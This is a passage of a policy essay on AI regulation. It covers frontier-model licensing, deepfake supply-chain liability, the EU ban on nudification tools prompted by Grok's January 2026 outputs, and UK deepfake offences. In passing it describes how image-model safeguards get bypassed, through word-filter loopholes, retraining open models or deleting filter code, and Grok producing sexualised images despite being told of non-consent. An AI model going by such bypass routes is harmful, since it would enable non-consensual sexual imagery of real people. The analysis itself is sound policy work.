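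Even with better staffing, policymakers would have to decide what happens when tests are inconclusive. Under OpenAI's deadline, a slow or confused evaluation ends in release, so a company could benefit from answering questions slowly. A licence would give the company a reason to help the evaluators finish, because the model would stay off the market until they did. It would also sometimes delay harmless and useful models only because there were too few evaluators. That delay is easier to accept for a model that might escape human control than for one that is slightly better at writing code.

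Licences can also protect incumbents. Khan describes the audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. How much this matters depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can probably afford an audit, but a delay of several months could ruin it while a larger rival still had revenue from existing products. Public funding for the tests and a fixed timetable would help small companies most, though a fixed timetable again risks leaving evaluations unfinished.

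Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because licensing would in effect ban the open release of some models, and its supporters should admit this. Developers can submit a model for testing before they publish it, but a government power to reverse a deployment would be useless because nobody can recall the copies. Evaluators would therefore have to test the model with its safeguards removed, as a hostile user might modify it. Some models that would pass as a monitored online service would fail that test. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to models with a specific dangerous ability, though it still would not bind a Chinese company that published a comparable model.

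A government could also use the power to block models to punish companies it dislikes. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An administration willing to do that could also find a reason to fail Anthropic's next model. Despite the risk to his company, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still wants the government to have this power, but under a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

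American administrative law already offers some protection because, as Khan notes, agencies must normally consult the public and give reasons when they change binding rules. Congress could add published test criteria, a written decision for each model and a quick appeal to a court. These safeguards work best when the test has a clear result. When experts disagree about a model, a judge will usually defer to the agency's technical judgement, so a biased official would have the most freedom in those cases.

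## Making the whole deepfake supply chain liable

Officials with the power to block frontier models would use it mainly to prevent harm that has not happened yet. Deepfakes already have victims, and the best data on them concern children.

### Counting the harm

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the British charity, which searches worldwide for such material, found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Its other counts, including the number of reports, changed by very different amounts. The number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the totals marked "about" are calculated from the charity's other figures.

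| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | Down about a third |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

Offenders seem to have moved from stills to video. The AI videos were also unusually violent, with 65 per cent falling into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI.

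*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI stills in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 12,600, nearly three times the 2025 figure but only 1.8 times the 2024 figure. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that these are not counts of individual children, because one offender may make many images of the same child. Britain's National Crime Agency reports nearly 1,000 arrests a month, but that figure covers online child sexual abuse of every kind.

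Surveys come closer to counting victims. UNICEF, the campaign network ECPAT and Interpol estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and their parents. In some of the countries the rate was 1 in 25, which Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) wrongly gives as the overall rate. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain sent a removal service 420 reports of sexual images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of those images may have been edited without AI.

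The evidence on adults and on fraud is weaker, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) claims that from 2022 to 2023 sexual deepfakes rose by over 400 per cent and deepfake fraud by 3,000 per cent. The group's policy paper, *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), cites the sources. The first figure is from Home Security Heroes, which reviews security products and counted videos it found online. The second is from Onfido, which sells identity checks and counted suspected deepfakes among attempts to pass them. A rise of 3,000 per cent could mean that ten attempts became 310, and some of the rise could reflect new customers or better detection.

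Such numbers also change as people repeat them. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) reports a 464 per cent rise in deepfake pornography, starting from 2019 in the abstract but from 2022 in the introduction. Its footnote leads to the same vendor's report.

In January 2024 researchers found more than 100 deepfake adverts on Facebook in which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, seemed to promote an investment scheme. The adverts cost over $15,000 to run. They may have reached 400,000 people, but nobody knows how many of them lost money.

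### The four links

Miotti and Wasil would put duties on everyone in what they call the deepfake supply chain. They reason that a few companies make capable image and voice models, while billions of people could use them, and that some victims never learn that a deepfake of them exists.

| Link | Examples | Duty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Anyone who makes or spreads a deepfake | Not to do so | Criminal and civil |
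| Model developers | OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, DeepFaceLab | Build models that cannot or will not make deepfakes, show that the safeguards are hard to get round, keep illegal material out of training data | Negligence |
| Model providers | OpenAI, GitHub, the forum MrDeepFakes | Know their customers, watch for abuse, cut off abusers | Negligence |
| Compute providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM | The same as model providers | Negligence |

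In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless. Miotti and Wasil write that companies "must show" they took precautions, which would move much of that burden onto the company.

The duty on training data responds to a 2023 finding by Stanford researchers that LAION-5B, a dataset developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models, contained child abuse images. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it, though no law required it to. In one passage Miotti and Wasil want developers to "guarantee" that their data are lawful, and in another to use reasonable techniques, but only the second is realistic for a dataset of more than five billion images.

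Their example for compute providers is Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They write that Amazon's cloud service withdrew its computing power after outsiders found sexual material involving children. But the article they cite is about a different company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai. As this mix-up shows, several companies may stand between the owner of the chips and the person making the image, so a law would have to name the one that must check.

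Miotti and Wasil compare their plan with three existing systems. Banks must verify their customers' identities, assess the risk of money laundering, monitor transactions and report crimes. Laws against child abuse images impose penalties at every stage from production to hosting. Makers of satellite-navigation chips must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them to guide weapons.

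Each comparison fits only part of the plan. A navigation chip can measure its own speed, but an image model has no way to tell whether the person shown consented. Child abuse images are illegal regardless of consent, and even there the law does not punish camera makers. Britain comes closest to the proposal by making it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate such images, as *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports. That offence depends on the model's purpose, so it does not cover misuse of a general image model.

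### The New Jersey school pictures

In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. The girls reportedly did not know exactly who had made the pictures, whether copies still existed or how the school had punished anyone.

The law at the time gave them little help. A state senator thought the case amounted to online harassment, but he wanted prosecutors to be able to treat it as something more serious. Federal law banned child pornography, but it was unclear whether prosecutors would apply it to these pictures. New Jersey had no deepfake statute, although a bill had been proposed.

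Under the proposal, making and sharing the pictures would both be crimes, and the girls could sue the boys. They could also sue the company whose model the boys had used, and it would have to show that it had tried to prevent such images. The claim against the company could be worth more, because teenagers rarely have money. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues make the same point about deepfake creators in general, and add that a federal law, Section 230, protects American platforms from most liability for what their users post.

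Today the boys could face charges under two laws from 2025, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and a New Jersey statute that also lets victims sue. Deepfake creators therefore face much more legal risk than they did in 2023. Neither law requires the developer of a general image model to show that it took care to prevent deepfakes.

The proposal is less certain to have prevented the pictures. A large American service's filters might have refused the boys' requests, but if they used an app run from abroad, or software already on a home computer, nobody subject to American courts would have been monitoring them.

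### What would count as reasonable steps

Miotti and Wasil list safeguards but do not say how well they must work. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of a million abusive requests still lets 1,000 through, and a jury shown one of the resulting pictures might give little weight to the filter's overall success rate.

American courts sometimes weigh negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

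B < P × L

Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and is expected to prevent 200 sexual deepfakes in that time, and a court values the harm of each at $50,000. The filter would prevent $10 million of harm, so a company that omits it is negligent. If a small project's filter would cost the same but prevent only ten deepfakes, it would prevent $500,000 of harm, and omitting it is not negligent. The test is therefore strictest for large services, which often have filters already, while the obscure projects that abusers prefer may escape liability.

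Other proposals use different tests of fault. From the easiest for a developer to satisfy to the hardest, they are:

- **Intent.** A British bill of 2023 would have covered people who made equipment in order to create intimate images without consent. Miotti and Wasil object that a developer could simply claim to have had consensual images in mind.
- **Reason to know.** Davis Wright Tremaine's *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?* (2024) describes a rule proposed by the US Federal Trade Commission. It would reach AI developers who knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their product for impersonation fraud.
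- **Negligence.** This is Miotti and Wasil's test. The Future of Life Institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) suggests adding it to an American bill on intimate images, so that a victim could sue a developer that negligently left out reasonable safeguards.
- **Ease of misuse.** For two other bills, the institute wanted developers to be liable if their systems could copy a real person "without extraordinary effort". A developer could take every normal precaution and still be liable.

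The institute also noted that penalties can be too small to change a developer's behaviour. One of the bills, the NO AI FRAUD Act, set minimum damages of $50,000 per violation for offering a cloning service, but offering the service might count as a single violation no matter how many people it harmed. The institute would have set the minimum at $50,000 per victim, which for 30 girls would raise it from $50,000 to $1.5 million.

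AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) proposes a more lenient EU ban that would cover only systems whose makers neither build in adequate safeguards nor take corrective action. A developer could then fix an unforeseen weakness without having broken the law, but the fix would not help the first victims.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think American courts could start holding developers liable without a new statute, by treating a model as a defectively designed product if it makes anonymous, untraceable sexual images of identifiable people. They would also let victims claim the developer's profits. They concede that product law may not reach political deepfakes, but expect the same safeguards to reduce those too. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, argue that consumer-protection law has no liability regime for these scams.

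A victim would still have to show which model made the picture. The Future of Life Institute wants every output to carry the model's name and version, its developer and the time of creation, but people can often strip such data out. Asked about this in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, said the law need not catch every developer, because the risk of being caught would change what developers publish. That risk may deter established companies but is less likely to deter an anonymous programmer.

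Proving that a model is safe is also difficult, because the direct way to check whether it will produce child abuse images is to prompt it for them, and making such images is a crime. Britain has moved to let approved bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models, and the charity wants testing before release to be compulsory for all developers. Without such an exemption, a developer could not lawfully gather some of the evidence the proposal calls for.

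### Would open image models survive?

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can log requests, limit or ban users, and fix the model when someone finds a weakness. OpenAI offered its image model DALL-E this way. DeepFaceLab's developers let people download their face-swapping tools, and could do none of these things afterward.

Miotti and Wasil list access through a company's servers as one possible precaution but don't require it. Yet when they discuss the fake Joe Biden phone call of January 2024, they predict that malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs", meaning through such servers. That could happen only if nobody offered capable models for download. Their demand for safeguards that are hard to circumvent also suggests restricting downloads, since anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it.

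Negligence law can make a developer pay damages for a careless release and may discourage the next one, but even a complete end to open releases would leave existing copies in use. Many image models run on an ordinary gaming computer, so no compute provider would notice their use. Ending open releases would still have some benefit, because abusers would be left with ageing tools while newer models make more convincing video.

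Supporters of open models object that a ban would hurt honest users most. Artists adapt these models to their own style, researchers examine them for flaws, and small firms use them without sending private pictures to a large company. A ban would also protect the big developers from cheap competition, as it would with open-weight language models.

OpenAI, IBM and YouTube backed a narrower proposal, a 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, which would give Americans rights over digital copies of their voice and face. The bill aimed its liability for tools at products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that even this would threaten tools with lawful uses. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, complains that tests of a tool's main purpose miss general models that people are actively using for abuse. According to Fenwick's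 *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026), senators introduced another version in May 2026 that may bring new duties for AI platforms.

A compromise is possible if courts judge the developer's conduct at the time of release. A developer that had removed sexual images from its training data and tested the model would have a defence, even if someone else later undid those precautions. Developers could keep releasing open models under that rule, but only if lawmakers dropped the demand that safeguards be hard to circumvent.

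Sites that distribute models are a better target than the people who have already downloaded them. MrDeepFakes, which offered models and took requests for fakes of particular people, closed in May 2025, saying a critical service provider had withdrawn service. Pressure on suppliers can apparently shut down a large site, though its users may go elsewhere.

### What monitoring would cost in privacy

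To recognise abusers, a provider would have to know who its customers are and examine their requests. Image requests can reveal someone's health, sexuality or politics, and a log linking those requests to a verified name would be valuable to blackmailers and some governments.

A detector would often flag innocent requests because most requests are innocent. Suppose people make 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is for an abusive deepfake. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 9,900 abusive requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only 9 per cent of the flags would be correct. At that error rate, refusing a flagged request does little harm, but closing the account or calling the police would do far more.

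Compute providers are less able than banks to spot misuse, because a bank has to see a payment to make it, while a cloud company can rent out a machine without seeing what the customer does on it. Checking customers' identities would be a modest burden, but searching private workloads for deepfakes would expose the data of hospitals, law firms and every other customer. Lawmakers should have much better evidence that deepfake makers depend on rented machines before requiring such searches.

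### Labelled sexual fakes

Miotti and Wasil use ControlAI's definition of a deepfake, which does not clearly cover sexual deepfakes labelled as AI-made. Yet they argue that watermarks are not enough because many websites openly describe their sexual deepfakes as AI-made, and the women depicted still feel shame and distress.

A court might close this gap by judging the picture without its label, but lawmakers could settle the matter by dropping deception from the test for sexual images and keeping it for fraud. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* similarly defines deepfakes by their use for sexual imagery, fraud or misinformation. The institute also praised the DEFIANCE Act, an American bill on sexual forgeries, for covering forgeries even when they carry a disclaimer. A ban without a deception test would depend heavily on how it defines consent. AlgorithmWatch wants consent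 to be free, informed, explicit and specific to the context, and would generally exempt pictures of people who do not exist.

### A vehicle for wider regulation?

In the *TIME* interview, published in January 2024, Leahy called liability for deepfakes "a very politically popular position" and a first step towards controlling much more capable AI. He also asked for a compute cap. The next month, an open letter with the same title as ControlAI's summary called for criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or facilitate harmful deepfakes. Claims Journal's *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) names Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, as the letter's organiser.

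In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current superintelligence campaign, wrote in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that the group had begun with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise". One commenter called the deepfake campaign misleading, accused it of using "extremely cherry-picked statistics", and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The commenter added that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it substantially because of deepfakes would clearly fail a cost-benefit test.

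Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He said that deepfakes make scams and identity theft much easier, and that most people find sexual fakes abhorrent whatever they think about extinction. He also invited the commenter, who had asserted the result of a cost-benefit analysis without showing it, to make that case. The complaint about statistics is fair for the two vendor figures, but the later surveys of children support Alfour's view that the harm is serious.

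Miotti and Wasil present their plan as an example of regulating AI as a technology, and this wider aim probably affected its design. The customer checks they want from cloud companies would also help a government monitor large training runs. A plan concerned only with deepfakes would more naturally begin with purpose-built tools and the sites that spread deepfakes. The cloud checks may be worthwhile for frontier models, but they would do little to stop deepfakes made on a home computer.

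## Bans on AI tools that make sexual images of real people

Several governments have started by targeting nudification tools, which are built to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual picture. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that users need only an email address to sign up and get the first few pictures free. Criminal law can punish the person who uploads the photo, but usually only after the victim has found the picture and worked out who made it. A ban on the tool applies before any picture exists, and closing one popular site affects all its users at once. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped steer the EU's ban through the European Parliament, called this stopping the images "at source", as Kitson reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

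### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a general chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did much to bring about the EU's ban. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photos that others had posted to undress the women in them. They replied to a photo with a request, often to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok posted the result in public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The *New York Times* counted more narrowly and estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images from a nine-day period were sexualised pictures of women. The campaign group also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, based on only about 100 pictures in the sample.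 Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The group counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes. It did not examine the requests, so its figure does not show how many images were made from photos of people who had not consented. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to "thousands of nude images", which is consistent with the group's broader count of millions of sexualised images.

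X at first blamed users for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. When Reuters journalists tried Grok later that month, it still produced sexualised pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests, in many cases after they had told it that the person did not consent.

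Indonesia and Malaysia responded fastest, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January and restoring it after X promised safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had fined X €120 million under the same law in December for transparency failures. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said EU law already allowed an order to change the feature or switch it off. Agerpres (2026) reported that about 50 MEPs wanted to go further and ban nudification apps from the EU market.

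X changed the Grok feature before any of the investigations could have finished. It has a well-known brand, paying advertisers and offices that officials can visit. The anonymous companies behind most nudification sites have much less to lose, so X's response to pressure is a poor guide to theirs.

### How the ban got into the AI Act

Earlier EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, and McNamara told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna" in it. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), the older rules applied only after the harm was done and relied on victims to find and report the images. They also put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurred on small sites, often offshore.

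The ban became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Spain suggested it to the other member states. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the idea but insisted that it must not delay the package. Member states included a version in their negotiating position in March 2026, Parliament wanted one too, and the two sides reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

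Legislators had another reason to pass the package quickly. They wanted to postpone the AI Act's main safety rules, those for high-risk systems, before they took effect on 2 August 2026. The package delayed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also added the ban on nudification tools, one of the Act's strictest prohibitions, which would almost certainly have taken longer to pass as a separate bill.

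### What the EU now forbids

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for a nude photo does not count as consent to a fake one.

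Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant there, and the only exception is for people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigating a crime.

Neither point requires anyone to be deceived, so the ban also covers fakes labelled as AI-made. "Realistic" refers to how the person looks or sounds, so it includes a believable body in an absurd setting but not a cartoon.

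The January scandal prompted the ban, but many of the pictures that outraged people would fall outside it. The recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexual activity, so point (ba) does not cover an ordinary bikini picture.

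A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

A deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the material. The Act's general provisions exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc is too broad in writing that the ban covers anyone who uses AI for this purpose. If a boy uses AI at home to make a nude image of a classmate, that is a matter for criminal law. The ban does apply to a business that makes such images to order, because the business is a deployer.

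The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, as Jarovsky points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). An operator with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. A profitable site might treat that as a cost of doing business, but an order to leave the market would hurt it more.

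### Three cases

A website that advertises undressing anyone from a single photo is intended to produce nudes of real people, so the only open issue is consent. Such sites typically make the user tick a box saying that the person in the photo has agreed. This falls far short of the standard in the recitals, under which a site needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick from someone else doesn't demonstrate that person's consent, so the site is almost certainly illegal. A studio that made synthetic scenes with adult performers, and kept their verified agreement to each scene, could comply.

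A company might run a general image model on its own servers with a filter that blocks the word "naked" but lets through "remove her clothes". The company did not intend the model to make sexual images of real people, but many users can get them with a plain request, and the company could easily have foreseen that they would try. It would need to show adequate safeguards, and one weak word filter would probably not be enough. Blaming the user, as X did, is no defence, because providers are legally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. If the company had trained its model to refuse, checked both requests and finished images, and blocked each workaround that users reported, an occasional failure would probably not make the whole system illegal.

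Open-weight models are the hardest case. If a developer publishes an image model with safeguards, and someone else retrains it on pornography and offers the result as an undressing service, that service is illegal for the same reason as the dedicated website. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) argued before the law passed that whoever removed the safeguards should be liable, and the final text mostly achieves this by excusing outcomes that need "significant technical modification".

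But the text does not define "significant". Retraining a model sounds significant, even though it may cost only a few hundred dollars, while deleting the one line of code that calls a filter does not. A developer whose only safeguard can be removed that easily may still be liable. The ban covers AI systems, not models, so it is also unclear whether it applies to a bare file of parameters, though the recitals do mention open-source releases. According to the recitals, corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system. Since copies of an open-source release can't be recalled, that probably means fixing the next version and asking hosting sites to remove altered versions.

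### Britain and the United States

In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would use its Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. Digital Watch describes the ban as part of a wider package, in which ministers also planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites that ignore British law. The word "designed" means the offence would cover dedicated websites, but a weak filter alone would not bring a general model within it. The EU's text is stronger on that point. The British plan is stronger against individuals, because a director who risks prosecution can't pass the penalty on to a company with no assets.

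The United States has no federal ban on the tools, but cities and states have tried other legal measures. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's unfair competition law. By June 2025, his office reported that ten were offline or no longer reachable from California. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 621, has extended liability to companies that knowingly help such sites operate. The law presumes that a company knew if it receives evidence that it is serving such a site and does not stop within 30 days.

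That rule covers companies that the EU's ban does not. The ban binds the providers and users of AI systems, but the sites also depend on other companies. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that in 2025, five of ten leading sites used Cloudflare, an internet services company, and six let people log in with a Google account. Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools that year, some after it had sued one advertiser. Shultz and colleagues want duties of care for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars.

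They also want the ban to cover "gateway" sites, which publish a page about a named woman with a link to a nudification tool beside her portrait. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages, compared with eight whose manipulated images were online. A gateway's owner may not provide or use an AI system, and so may fall outside Article 5.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

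Because making child abuse images is a crime, developers need a legal exemption before they can fully test their safeguards against them.

The EU's ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which, according to the recitals, includes legitimate testing of whether a system complies. But each member state has to provide that defence itself, so a developer that tests lawfully in one country may commit an offence by running the same test in another. Britain's exemption for approved testers is clearer but narrower. American federal law offers a defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, which is of little use to a team that needs to try thousands of requests.

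Developers can partly test whether a model could make sexual images of children without producing any such images. They can check separately whether it will generate adult nudity and whether it will generate children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous because it could probably combine them. These checks reveal little about whether the finished product's filter would block the combined images.

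The problem is easier for tests involving adults, because volunteers can consent. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, describes a test without volunteers. He and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, gave ten nudification sites a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist, because they did not want to upload a real person's photo. None of the sites rejected it on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment and six showed a nude result for free. This shows that the sites work as advertised, but not that they broke the law, which protects only identifiable people. A site could claim that it would have refused a real photo. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with donated photos. The safe harbour would be much cheaper to set up.

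### Unclear safeguards and lawful uses

Developers can reasonably complain that the law doesn't specify how effective their safeguards must be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals accept state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recitals list examples such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse, but don't set an acceptable failure rate. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so companies face the Act's heaviest fines without final guidance for at least the first five weeks.

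Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and whether a system met a fixed failure rate would depend on which requests the tester chose. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who support the ban, point out that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail. They think a system should stay legal if users can bypass its safeguards only with considerable effort. The Commission could adopt that as a working test and specify which bypasses count. For example, it could require safeguards to withstand clever wording but not retraining.

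The objection that the ban catches legitimate uses is weaker. The recitals exclude virtual try-on tools that reveal nothing intimate, medical simulations with the patient's consent, pictures of people who do not exist, and edits to an existing nude that don't expose more of the body. Doctors can also use such systems in an emergency when a patient cannot consent. Satire is the main legitimate use that the ban restricts. It forbids a realistic nude made to mock a president unless he agrees, but allows a crude cartoon. Losing photorealism would harm satirists less than a general exception would harm victims, because offenders would claim it.

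The burden on developers of open models depends largely on how regulators interpret "significant technical modification". If they count ordinary retraining as significant, a careful developer can keep publishing its models. Otherwise, the developer is responsible for what other people do with them, and its safest course is not to release an image model in Europe.

### Enforcement against offshore sites

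On the morning the EU ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz could still open, from Germany and Italy, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the result is consistent with the objection that offshore operators will ignore it.

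National authorities are the main enforcers. The EU's AI Office is responsible where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Grok falls under the AI Office on both grounds. National authorities are responsible for most nudification sites, including at least two that send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A week before the ban started, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper basis for enforcement. The Austrian Greens' *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026) says Austria had missed its deadline for naming an authority by more than a year.

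The European Commission has begun with companies it can reach, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the EU ban started to apply what they do to keep these tools off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Google Search may be the most useful of the four to target. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, looked for dedicated nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores and found none, but Google's first results led straight to pages comparing nudification websites. Indicator reports that the tools often do have apps in both stores. The findings may differ because Offlimits searched only for apps aimed specifically at nudes, and some tools are presented as ordinary photo editors.

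### Have earlier bans reduced traffic?

Official pressure can make a site withdraw from one country. Three nudification sites with about 100,000 monthly visits from Australians left Australia in November 2025 after a warning from the country's internet regulator, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). Nobody has published figures on how many of those visitors went to a rival site.

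ClothOff, one of the best-known tools, is a less encouraging example. On 1 October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the British Virgin Islands company behind it to stop processing Italians' data (Liguori and Ciapparelli, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, 2025). Indicator found that the site's main domain had 1.98 million visits worldwide that October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Italian traffic may have fallen, but the order did not stop the site from growing elsewhere.

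Worldwide counts exist for several dates. The first comes from San Francisco's lawsuit, and the second from *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* by ISD, a think tank that studies online harm.

| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 16 named in the lawsuit | About 33 million |
| May 2025 | 31 found by ISD | Almost 21 million |
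| October 2025 | Ten leading sites tracked by Indicator | Over 10 million |
| October 2026 | The ten most visited, according to Mantzarlis | Over 38 million |

Each row covers different sites, so these figures don't show a trend. The closest to a proper comparison comes from Indicator, which found that visits to its ten sites rose by 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025. The San Francisco case was under way during that period, and MrDeepFakes had already closed. ISD adds that when a tool disappears, new versions quickly replace it, often using the old name to attract users. None of this isolates the effect of a ban, since traffic might have grown even faster without one.

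The EU's ban offers a better test. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, about a sixth of their total. If that share falls sharply over the next year while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably working. However, some Europeans will hide their location, and researchers would have to add any new sites that replace these ten.

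## Criminal offences, takedown duties and the right to sue

A ban on nudification tools does little for someone whose fake nude image is already online. Other laws deal with the people who make or share such images and with the platforms that carry them.

### What counts as a crime

In England and Wales, sharing an intimate picture without consent is a crime whether the picture is real or fake. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. They don't have to prove that the defendant wanted to humiliate anyone or showed anyone the picture. Asking is an offence even if nobody makes the picture and the person asked lives abroad, as when a customer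 commissions a fake on a foreign forum. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse. Fakes of children fall under older and harsher laws on child abuse images.

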